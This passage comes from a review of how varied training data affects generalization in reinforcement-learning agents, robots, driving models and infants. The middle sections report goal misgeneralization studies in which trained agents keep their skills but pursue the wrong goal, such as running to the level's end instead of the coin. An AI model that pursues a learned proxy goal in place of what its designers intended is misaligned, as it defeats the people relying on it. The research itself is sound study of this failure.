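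Another experiment tested the effect of richer views more directly. The task was to find an object by colour and shape, such as a red ball, when a second object shared its colour or shape. Training covered 96 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, and the test used the other four: hats and ice lollies in red and green. One network controlled an agent that walked up to the object. Another, identical except for its final layer, answered "left" or "right" from a still image of the agent's first view. On the new combinations, the agent scored 100% and the still-image classifier scored 80%.

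Hill and colleagues conclude that seeing each object from many positions helped the agent learn colour and shape more systematically. But the agent also had better views during the test, because it could walk closer before choosing, while the classifier had to judge from a distance. That distance may also be why the classifier scored only 95% on the training combinations. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on images from many positions and then test both networks on the same still image. In an earlier comparison on the same kind of task, the agent scored 97% and an agent in a flat grid scored 91%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

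The instructions might have taught the agents to separate colour from shape, since they used a word for each. Hill and colleagues tested this with a grid task in which agents had to collect four matching objects. Some agents received an instruction naming the objects, while others had to try one and see whether it brought a reward. The agents without instructions learned more slowly, but their performance dropped by a similar amount between familiar and new combinations. Language was therefore not the only cause of the generalization, although Hill and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

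The researchers did not test whether richer views can make up for fewer objects, but their placing experiments suggest that this substitution has limits. Agents in the 3D room scored over 90% after practising with about 20 objects but only 63% after practising with three, though the two tasks differed in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that their most realistic room was far simpler than the real world and that they had not explained why the networks generalized.

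### How many levels a game needs

An agent can also memorize the places it trains in. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun to measure this. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, its only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could choose exactly how many to use.

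Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so agents given fewer levels replayed them more often. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by two convolutional networks, one with three layers and one with more.

| Training levels | Three layers, old levels | Three layers, new levels | Deeper, old levels | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
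| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 4,000 levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. The three-layer network needed about 16,000 levels to do the same. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore depends on its architecture, and it also depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only with around 128,000 training mazes.

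With the number of levels fixed at 500, Cobbe and colleagues also improved results by covering random patches of the picture, penalizing large weights, or sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. The random actions helped most, possibly because they put the agent in situations it would not otherwise have reached, which adds variety without adding levels.

The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these are in-distribution tests. They show how many training levels an agent needs before it stops relying on memory, but not what happens when a feature shared by all those levels changes.

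### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels where an agent could reach the coin either by looking for it or by going as far right as possible. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

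The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skills would have failed differently, for example by walking into the first enemy. Going right is a behavioural shortcut, like recognizing cows by looking for grass.

An agent's score can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained in this way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A program that only cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in the way.

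The agent trained on 100,000 levels, which is plenty by the standard of Cobbe and colleagues' experiments. The levels varied in their platforms, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the end. More levels of this kind would only have given the agent more examples in which going right worked.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Placing it randomly in more levels helped further. The coloured digits needed a much larger share of unusual examples because their labels were noisy, so even the shape rule was wrong a quarter of the time. Getting the coin, by contrast, always brings the reward. If an agent that keeps going right still hits a moved coin about 55% of the time, it misses the reward in only about 0.9% of all training levels, but it gains nothing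 in return.

A better rule may still be harder to learn. In another experiment, agents had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that going to the corner still earns reward when the cheese is nearby, whereas going right often earns none when a coin is placed at random in a level.

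Training can also be consistent with more than two possible goals. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable to find out whether the CoinRun agents were heading for it or just going right. The agents went straight through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and those values did not clearly change when the coin was in view. The same training led two parts of one network to rely on different shortcuts.

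Sometimes it is unclear which goal would be wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so an engineer who wanted the agent to look for lines would have had to include lines of other colours in its training.

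### Situations missing from training

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure in a game where the agent collects apples and avoids monsters. Shields bring no reward, but they protect the agent and destroy any monster that hits it. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples.

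An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200. Its games were long enough to include periods without monsters, so it had learned that shields were useless at those times. Shah and colleagues describe this as a benefit of more diverse training. It is also a clear case of coverage, because the training included the situation in the test.

An agent can receive the correct information without changing its behaviour. In another of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and trained beside a partner that always knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, which were included in the agent's input. In training, following the partner had been a reliable way to succeed.

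Langosco and colleagues found that changing only the quantities of objects can lead agents to pursue the wrong goal. Their agents used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the agents were later tested with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys.

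In most of these experiments, the researchers built the training or the test to expose a particular shortcut, so the results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. An exception is the agent with the partner, which Shah and colleagues studied but other researchers had built for a different purpose.

### XLand

An engineer who notices that the coin is always in the same place can vary its position, but nobody can list every regularity in a complicated world. Open-ended training tries to avoid this problem by varying almost everything and generating new tasks as the agent improves.

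In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained an agent in a 3D environment called XLand. A program generates the landscape, places the objects and gives each player a goal that combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The other players can help the agent, compete with it or do nothing. The agent sees the world in first person and receives its own goal but not the other players' goals. It trained on about 700,000 different games.

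The main test had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven sets of co-players. The researchers kept these combinations out of training but used a similar process to generate the training tasks. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Many of these were situations the generator could not produce or would produce very rarely, so they are a better test of generalization to new conditions.

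The final agent earned some reward in every generated test task that a person could solve. This standard is easy to meet, because a single rewarded moment in a two-minute game is enough. The results on the hand-written tasks are more informative. On average, the agent met its goal in 585 of 900 time steps, and even a perfect player would need some of the 900 steps to reach the right objects.

In one hand-written task, the agent had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation it never met in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp, or may just have a habit of disturbing things when it has no solution. Either behavior would be useful in a new situation, but a single selected episode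 is weak evidence that the agent understood what a ramp is.

The varied training also made new tasks easier to learn. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent started at 39% of the maximum reward and reached 77% after about 30 minutes of further training on each task. A new agent given the same amount of training reached 9% and usually earned no reward.

### Choosing which tasks to train on

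A huge supply of tasks is not very useful if most are too easy or too hard, so XLand's training program tested each proposed task before using it. The agent and a second player that acted at random each played the task ten times. The program accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent usually did better than the random player, and the random player scored poorly. As the agent improved, the accepted tasks changed. The program also trained several agents at once and adjusted the acceptance thresholds by copying them, with small changes, from the agents that did best.

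Stooke and colleagues measured how much this automatic selection helped. They compared agents by the score each matched or exceeded on 90% of the test tasks, so an agent could not do well by mastering only the easy ones. Removing the selection lowered this score by about 65%. Early in training, an agent with neither the selection nor a special reward for exploring learned nothing useful. In these comparisons, the selected and unselected tasks came from the same generator, so the agent needed to meet tasks at a suitable time as well as have a varied supply of them.

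DeepMind's next version gave agents several attempts at each task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules that could be hidden from the player, such as one that replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a new object when they come close together. The agent, called AdA, had to discover any hidden rules by experimenting. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, but it remembered earlier attempts at the same task. This is a form of in-context learning in which the agent's own experiments replace the examples in a prompt.

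The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks and on hand-written ones, all outside the training set. With more attempts, it improved on over 80% of the generated tasks. On 30 of the hand-written tasks, its median score rose at least as fast as that of trained human players. Comparisons of absolute scores are less reliable because the players reported a delay in the controls.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing AdA's training tasks: at random, with a filter similar to the earlier one, and by estimated regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score, and they estimated it from errors in the agent's predictions. The regret-based method kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and reused each one for as long as its estimate stayed high. Both the filter and the regret-based method did much better than random choice, and the regret-based method did best,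 especially when AdA had many attempts.

Agents also scored higher on test tasks when they trained on a more varied pool. The Adaptive Agents Team compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. Each task combines a world with a game, so the larger pool needed only 12.5 times as many worlds and ten times as many games. The gain from the larger pool was greater for a larger network and on the tasks where agents did worst. The team suggests that large networks are especially likely to overfit to a smaller pool, which agrees with the finding by Raventós and colleagues that larger transformers needed more tasks before they stopped memorizing.

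Architecture still mattered a great deal. A simple recurrent network of the same total size did not learn to adapt across attempts, but adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's performance. AdA could learn to experiment from varied tasks only because its network could use the information in its memory. The team used one set of starting weights for each of these comparisons, after finding little difference between repeated runs.

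### When automatic choice goes wrong

Choosing tasks by regret can favor tasks on which the agent cannot improve. Suppose a generator can make a room with two identical doors, a prize behind one of them and no clue to which. An agent that guesses wins half the time, so its regret is 0.5 however long it trains. Its regret in a maze might be only 0.3, but practice could reduce that to zero. A program that always picks the task with the highest regret will keep choosing the room and never use the maze.

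*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning can stop early for this reason. Once an agent's regret on the worst levels is as low as it can be, the agent learns nothing more from a program that selects only those levels, even if it could still improve on others. Their method continues to train the agent on other levels without increasing its worst-case regret, and in their experiments the agent kept learning.

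*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes selection by regret as a way to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal, so it might also help with problems like the moved coin. An agent that always goes right has high regret in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so the program should select those levels often even if the generator rarely makes them. But the program cannot select a level that the generator never makes. If every coin is at the right-hand end, going right has no regret, and selection by regret does not expose the shortcut.

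### Where the XLand agents failed

Some of the first XLand agent's failures came from gaps in its training. In one hand-written task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach its target. Instead, it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place the agent could not escape, so it had never had a reason to avoid one. The agent also failed at tasks that required several ramps.

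Another task required the agent to make a second player stand on a particular floor. The other player always followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk there. It never discovered this, because it did not experiment with the other player's behaviour. After 30 minutes of further training on an easier version of the task, it consistently led the other player to the right floor. The network could therefore learn the behaviour, but its earlier training had not taught the agent to look for it.

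People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA failed at it. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. A pool of 25 billion tasks can still contain very few examples of a particular kind of problem, just as 100,000 CoinRun levels contained no moved coins.

The improvised ramp shows that an agent can sometimes do something useful in a situation the generator never produced. The chasm and the tool task suggest that it could not do so reliably. DeepMind chose the hand-written tasks to be varied and easy for people to understand, so the results do not give a failure rate for unfamiliar tasks in general.

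### Newer worlds

Earle and Togelius (2024) argue in *Autoverse* that open-ended learning tends to stall at a low level of ability partly because the training worlds vary too little. In their grid-based games, the layout and almost every rule can change. For example, a new rule might turn a wall into food when the player approaches it. Agents that could see the current game's rules scored 166 on new games, compared with 152 for agents that could not. This suggests that the rules differed enough to matter, but the experiment did not compare agents trained on more and less varied rules, so it does not directly test the argument.

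Other researchers have extended the approach to different kinds of world. *Kinetix* (2024) trains general agents on open-ended control tasks with simulated physics, and *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a generalist agent for virtual worlds.

Language models can help design the training worlds too. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that had learned to navigate virtual homes from millions of frames of expert routes. In their example, the agent reached the fridge in one room but failed from the same starting point after they rearranged the furniture. They gave a language model a map of the agent's path and asked it to identify weaknesses, such as passing too close to obstacles. The model then moved furniture to make those weaknesses matter more, for example by narrowing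 a passage.

This could find useful variations that random rearrangement would miss, although the model sometimes incorrectly predicted where a piece of furniture would end up. Yeo and colleagues have so far shown only that the system can produce such rooms. They left it to future work to train an agent in them and compare it with one trained in randomly rearranged rooms.

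## Robots and cars in unfamiliar places

A simulator can produce another room in moments, but collecting training data in real kitchens requires bringing people and equipment into them. Many robots that handle objects learn by imitation. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arms remotely, and a model learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration.

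Robotics is a good test of the claim that varied training improves generalization, because demonstrations take so much time to record. In a week, a team can record many demonstrations in one kitchen or fewer in each of several kitchens, and it needs to know which will help more in a kitchen the robot has never seen.

### More places or more demonstrations

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured this trade-off with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. They recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, which people could carry to new places without bringing the robot. One task was to pick up a bottle, tip it over a mug and set it on a coaster. The other was to put a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

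For the main experiment, the researchers visited 32 places. In each place, they used a different bottle or mouse and collected about 110 usable demonstrations. They trained separate models on different subsets of the demonstrations and tested each model in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave each step of the task up to three points, and a model's score is the share of possible points it earned. The testers ran the models in a shuffled order, without knowing which was which.

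The table shows some of the results, grouped by the approximate number of demonstrations used in training.

| Demonstrations in total | Places | Demonstrations per place | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 2 | 110 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 230 | 8 | 28 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 230 | 32 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 900 | 8 | 110 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 900 | 16 | 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 900 | 32 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
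| 3,600 | 32 | 110 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Recording about 900 demonstrations in 32 places instead of 8 raised the pouring score from 0.63 to 0.84 and the mouse score from 0.56 to 0.87. Recording four times as many demonstrations in the same 8 places did not help. The scores fell slightly, though with 40 trials per model that may be chance.

A developer can also spread the demonstrations too thinly. When the total was 230, collecting seven demonstrations in each of 32 places gave a worse pouring score than collecting 28 in each of 8 places. Lin and colleagues found that scores levelled off at around 400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, so they recommend about 50 per place for tasks of this difficulty.

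They also varied places and objects separately. New objects were easier to handle than new places. After training on eight objects in a single room, the models scored about 0.8 with new objects in that room. After training with one object in eight places, the models scored 0.69 and 0.60 in new places.

Extra objects helped only when there were few places. When all the pouring demonstrations came from one place, using four bottles instead of one raised the score from 0.14 to 0.36. With 16 places, using four bottles in each did no better than using one, and the score on the mouse task fell from 0.70 to 0.63. The 16 places already supplied 16 different objects, which was probably enough variety in objects.

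The researchers then tried their recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. The robot succeeded in 87.5% of the towel trials and 90% of the charger trials, all in new places.

This success depended on DINOv2, the pre-trained image network described earlier, as well as on the 32 places. A pouring model that started from DINOv2 scored 0.90. On the same demonstrations, a network of the same design that started from random weights scored 0.03, and a smaller version of DINOv2 scored 0.66. A few dozen places were therefore enough only for a model that had already learned to interpret images from other data and was large enough to do it well.

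The experiment is strong evidence that places matter more than repetitions. But Lin and colleagues did not measure how similar the training and test places were, so the results could reflect transfer to different places or coverage of similar ones. A robotics team could check this by adding increasingly different rooms, as Madan and colleagues did with viewpoints.

### What the fitted curve predicts

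Lin and colleagues fitted a power law to the scores. If S is the score in new places and N is the number of training places, each with its own object, then

1 − S = β · N^(−α).

The left side is the shortfall from a perfect score. For the mouse task, β was 1.263 and α was 0.683. Doubling the number of places multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−0.683), or about 0.62, which is a 38% reduction. The curve predicts a score of 0.81 with 16 places and 0.88 with 32, and the measured scores were 0.79 and 0.92. For pouring, α was 0.579, so each doubling removes about a third of the shortfall. Scores did not follow a clear curve of this kind as the number of demonstrations increased, because the benefit of adding more soon ran out.

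The percentage stays steady, but each doubling requires more visits than the last. Going from 16 places to 32 takes 16 more visits, while going from 32 to 64 takes 32 more and gains fewer points. The researchers calculate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would require 1,191 places.

That forecast is speculative. It extends a curve based on only six points to 37 times the largest number of places tested, which was 32. The curve also gives a shortfall of 1.26 for a single place, which is impossible, so it is only approximate even within the measured range. It eventually falls to zero, but some errors may come from the gripper or the learning method and remain however many places the team visits. Lin and colleagues considered adding a minimum shortfall to the formula but judged six points too few to estimate it.

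### Cleaning about 100 homes

Pouring and towel folding take a few movements, but *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, tests robots on jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom in a home that was not in the training data. It uses a vision-language-action model, which is a network trained on images and text and then also trained to produce robot movements. The model first writes the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then moves the arms to carry it out.

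Black and colleagues thought it infeasible to collect enough robot data to cover every plausible situation in jobs this long. They recorded about 400 hours of data with wheeled robots in real homes and combined it with data from other robots, spoken instructions, and captioned images and questions from the web. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework.

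Physical Intelligence's shorter account, *π0.5* (2025), reports that performance rose steadily with the number of homes in the training data. After about 100 homes, it came close to that of a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test homes. The model still made mistakes, but by this estimate little of its remaining error was due to unfamiliarity with the test homes. The result concerns new homes of a broadly familiar kind, and a robot that copes with them might still fail in a restaurant kitchen.

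Physical Intelligence also removed one source of training data at a time and tested the resulting models on cleaning jobs and on moving named objects into a drawer. Some of these objects were of kinds missing from the robot data. The table shows the success rates.

| Training data | Cleaning jobs | Moving unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
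| Without the company's earlier data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference to the cleaning jobs but added 20 points when the robot had to recognize new kinds of object. As in the image experiments, variety helped most when it matched the kind of change in the test. Data from stationary robots in other homes mattered most, even though those robots could not drive around. This suggests that much of what they learned about handling household objects carried over.

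Removing a source also reduces the total amount of robot data, which could account for some of the loss. A fairer test would replace the missing hours with more data from the remaining sources.

### Removing the most varied fifth of the data

The company's next major test of the idea did control for the amount of data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained one version of a newer model without the 20% of the data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did substantially worse on short tasks for which nobody had collected data, such as scooping rice into a cooker.

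Both versions had the same amount of data, so quantity does not explain the difference. Coverage might explain it, since the most varied fifth was also the most likely to contain movements similar to those in the tests. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to divide a very large dataset cleanly by diversity.

They also found that variety in the quality and speed of demonstrations can do harm. People fold laundry at different speeds and with different amounts of care, and a model that imitates all of them may learn a poor average of their methods. The researchers ranked their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% or all of them. Models trained in the usual way could get worse as the researchers added poorer demonstrations.

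Models that also received labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving as the dataset grew. The labels let a model learn what a clumsy fold looks like without learning to produce one, and the operator can then ask it for the highest quality. The benefit of varied demonstrations therefore depended on whether the model had the information to tell them apart. Environment labels serve a similar purpose in the theory of invariant learning.

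### Following the instruction or the scene

Robots can also learn shortcuts from the scene. In Ai and colleagues' data, a robot clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A model could learn to do this from the sight of the table alone and ignore the person's request. To test for this, the researchers asked the robot to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. In another test, they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data only included the reverse.

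This is close to the test of relevance proposed for the cow recognizer, because the instruction changed while the scene stayed familiar. Earlier models from the same company did poorly on both reversed tasks, and π0.7 did much better. In the microwave task, however, it needed a second model, pre-trained on web images, to generate pictures of what the scene should look like after each step. The models also differed in design and in the detail of their instructions, so we can't credit the improvement to varied data alone.

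In a broader test, the researchers gave the robot sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. π0.7 again followed far more of the instructions than its predecessors did, but the cause is uncertain here too.

### New robot bodies

A robot with longer arms or a different gripper may need different movements for the same task, so a new body is another kind of distribution shift. Ai and colleagues collected most of their laundry data on small two-armed robots. They then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a larger, heavier pair of industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time.

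Ten experienced human operators tried the same task for comparison, controlling the industrial arms remotely. They had folded shirts with the smaller robots but never with these arms, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators completed slightly more of the task on average, 90.9% against 85.6%.

The model had trained on other tasks with the industrial arms, so this is a new combination of a familiar task and a familiar body. It resembles the missing cells in the grid of colours and shapes, although working out the right movements is harder than working out a colour. In the researchers' example, people using the small robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, while π0.7 gripped it vertically with the larger arms. This example illustrates how the model adapted, but the success rate is better evidence that it adapted reliably.

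Transfer became harder as the robots' bodies became less alike. When the training data for a table-setting task came from several types of robot, even the older π0.5 did well on the robot tested. It did very poorly on the small arms when it had seen the tasks only on the large ones. These were different tasks, so the number of robot types may not explain the difference in performance. A direct test would keep the task and the hours of data fixed and vary only the number of robot types.

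### Coaching and what counts as new

In some of π0.7's most striking results, a person gave the robot instructions throughout. For example, the robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while someone told it each step, such as grasping the handle, opening the fryer and picking up the potato. Ai and colleagues say that asking for the whole job at once would not have worked. They later used the recorded instructions to train a model that gave the robot its steps automatically, and the robot then did about as well as it had with a person instructing it.

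This tests whether the robot can apply familiar movements to an unfamiliar appliance, which is useful. It is weaker evidence that the model can work out a new job, because a person supplied the sequence of steps.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the air fryer was. Nobody had recorded a robot doing these tasks for the training set, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from elsewhere. Ai and colleagues say that datasets this large make it hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen. They report that familiar tasks often succeed more than 90% of the time, while new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot, succeed 60 to 80% of the time. If some of the new tasks were partly familiar, the real gap between familiar and new tasks is wider.

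### Simulated kitchens

Simulation gives researchers tighter control over what the training data contain. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator with 365 kitchen tasks and 2,500 training kitchens. The kitchens combine 50 floor plans, copied from homes for sale in the United States, with 50 styles of fittings and surfaces, so they are less varied than 2,500 independent kitchens would be.

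To test the effect of kitchen variety, the researchers used a program to generate demonstrations of the same 17 simple tasks in 5, 25 or 2,500 kitchens. In ten other kitchens, the resulting models succeeded 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of the time. The 25 kitchens had the same number of floor plans as the 5, so the first gain of ten points seems to have come from changing the fittings and surfaces. Going from 25 to 2,500 kitchens, with new floor plans as well as new styles, added only another five points. The three models still differed after further training on demonstrations from the ten test kitchens, scoring 53.3%, 56.7% and 62.4%.

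The experiment with tasks is less controlled. Nasiriany and colleagues pre-trained models on human demonstrations of 50 or 300 tasks, then fine-tuned them on 50 demonstrations of each test task. The table gives the average success rates after fine-tuning.

| Test tasks | No pre-training | 50 tasks | 300 tasks | 300 tasks and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills, such as opening a drawer | 38.7% | 52.0% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
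| Multi-step tasks included in pre-training | 11.0% | 26.2% | 28.7% | 25.4% |
| Multi-step tasks left out of pre-training | 11.2% | 23.8% | 32.3% | 22.7% |

The additional tasks helped most with the multi-step tasks left out of pre-training, as we would expect if diversity improves generalization. But adding tasks also added demonstrations, so part of the gain could come from having more data.

The last column suggests that more data alone was not enough. The synthetic data added 1,615 hours to about 400 hours of human demonstrations, yet performance on the left-out tasks fell by almost ten points. The researchers attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the synthetic demonstrations. Those demonstrations also covered only 60 simple tasks, which tilted the training set heavily towards single skills.

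Without fine-tuning, the best of four models trained on the 300 tasks succeeded only 4.4% of the time on multi-step tasks left out of training, even in the kitchens used for training. It succeeded only 9.6% of the time on multi-step tasks it had practised, so most of the difficulty came from the tasks' length rather than their novelty. Simulated practice was more useful as a supplement to real data. Adding it to 140 real demonstrations raised the average success rate on four tasks in a real kitchen from 61.8% to 79.8%.

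Training in thousands of kitchens also gave little protection against other kinds of change. When Nasiriany and colleagues slightly moved the fully trained model's cameras, success on the practised multi-step tasks fell from 40.6% to 28.8%. Changing the starting angles of the robot's joints had a similar effect, while rewording the instructions lowered success by only about two points. A developer who wants a robot to tolerate a shifted camera probably has to shift the camera during training. After working with hand-held grippers, Lin and colleagues similarly advise starting each demonstration from a different height and angle, because otherwise the robot works only from certain starting positions.

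### Driving in the city after training in the country

Nobody can control the changes in light, weather and surroundings that a car encounters on the road. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) isolated some of these changes in a driving simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real roads. They trained a model to steer on a rural road, on a dry summer day, with other cars around. They then changed the surroundings, season, weather, time of day or type of road user, alone or in combination.

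A second model was trained on that condition and on the same kind of rural road at night. Success on urban roads by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although neither model had trained in a city. Success in the original condition fell slightly, from 100% to 98.3%.

The second model did better than the first in only five of the 12 unfamiliar conditions both faced, and worse in the other seven. In rural areas at night with animals on the road, the success rate fell from 86.2% to 80.8%, even though the second model had practised driving at night. On average across all 12 conditions, the two models were practically equal. With 100 test drives per condition, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Adding one training condition therefore changed where the model did well without making it more robust overall.

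A third model also trained on urban roads by day. In the city with animals on the road, it succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the model trained on one condition. Only the type of road user was new to the third model in this test, so the simplest explanation for most of this gain is that its training had included city surroundings.

These figures depend on the particular roads recorded as well as on the named conditions. The first model did much better in the city at night (84.8%) than by day (60.6%), although it was trained only in daylight, possibly because the daytime recordings happened to contain harder streets.

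All three models processed visual input with BLIP-2, a large network pre-trained on images and text. That choice affected success rates far more than the second training condition did. With BLIP-2, the average success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 88.5%, compared with 57.2% for a similar transformer whose vision was trained only on the driving data. BLIP-2 takes more than two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for a car, but the smaller pre-trained network DINO reached 84.0% at a practical speed. Architecture also mattered. Without pre-training, a convolutional network averaged 40.4%, nearly 17 points less than the transformer.

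Increasing the number of recorded drives in the same condition from 5 to 14 raised average success only slightly, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Mallak and Maalouf report a larger gain of 11.8 points, but they compare 5 spring drives with 14 summer drives, which mixes the effect of quantity with that of season. A model trained on a single autumn drive scored 51.5%, while the model trained on five spring drives scored 45.4%. The conditions recorded could therefore matter more than the number of drives.

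### What deployment records can show

A company that runs driverless cars or household robots eventually has a record of how often they fail in ordinary use. This record is the most direct evidence of how well the whole system copes, because it includes rare events that nobody thought to test in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence of why the system copes, since a low crash rate may result partly from varied training data, but also from better sensors, detailed maps, cautious driving rules or staff who can step in remotely.

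A system's record also depends on the conditions in which it operated. Physical Intelligence notes that most commercial robots work in tightly controlled places such as factories and warehouses, where the objects and their positions are known in advance. A spotless record there is little evidence of how a robot would perform in unfamiliar places. A car company can likewise keep its cars off difficult roads, or collect months of driving data in a city before carrying passengers there, so the city is no longer unfamiliar.

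We could learn more about training from companies' records if they included results from the first weeks in each new city and what the model had trained on. The most informative comparison would be to train two versions of the same system on equal hours of driving, one with data from a few cities and the other with data from many, and then test both on the same unfamiliar streets. Lin and colleagues could make that comparison with bottles and computer mice because failed attempts had minor consequences. With cars, much of it would have to be done in simulation or with a safety driver at the wheel.

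## Children, newborn animals and models trained on a child's view

Studies of early childhood show that infants see a surprisingly narrow range of things and still learn to recognize new ones. This complicates the obvious explanation that people generalize well because their experience is varied. That explanation seems to fit driving, for example. Most people who learn to drive in one town can manage in another, and they have already spent years among streets, weather and other people before their first lesson.

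### What infants see

Psychologists such as Linda Smith and Chen Yu put small cameras on infants' heads to study their early experience. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, analysed more than 72,000 images from 22 infants. The youngest had a face in view for about 15 minutes of every waking hour and the oldest for about 5. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, three people account for about 80% of the faces infants see in their first year.

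Objects follow the same pattern. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) counted how often each individual cup, spoon, chair or other common object appeared in recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. On average, the most frequent object in a category supplied 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the top three supplied 78%. The rest came from many objects that each appeared rarely.

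In an older diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis reported that nearly all of her one-year-old son's experience of "ducks" came from a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. She worried that he would not be able to generalize from so few examples. But laboratory studies have since found that infants of 6 to 12 months look towards the right picture when they hear a familiar name, even if they have never seen the particular object shown.

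The few objects still produce many different images. An infant may see the same cup upright, upside down, on the floor, in the dishwasher or half hidden, and two views of one cup can differ more than views of two different cups. Infants create some of this variety themselves by moving and handling things. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and their parents playing with 24 toys and found that the children's views of the toys were more diverse than the parents'.

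A web dataset has nearly the opposite composition. It might hold a hundred thousand cows, most of them shown in only one photograph. A toddler may know only one toy cow, but has seen it from every side, on the carpet, in the bath and under a blanket. The child's experience therefore covers few objects, sources or places, but many views of each object. Seeing the same toy against different backgrounds could also help the child avoid shortcuts, such as recognizing a cow by the grass behind it, although the head-camera studies did not test this.

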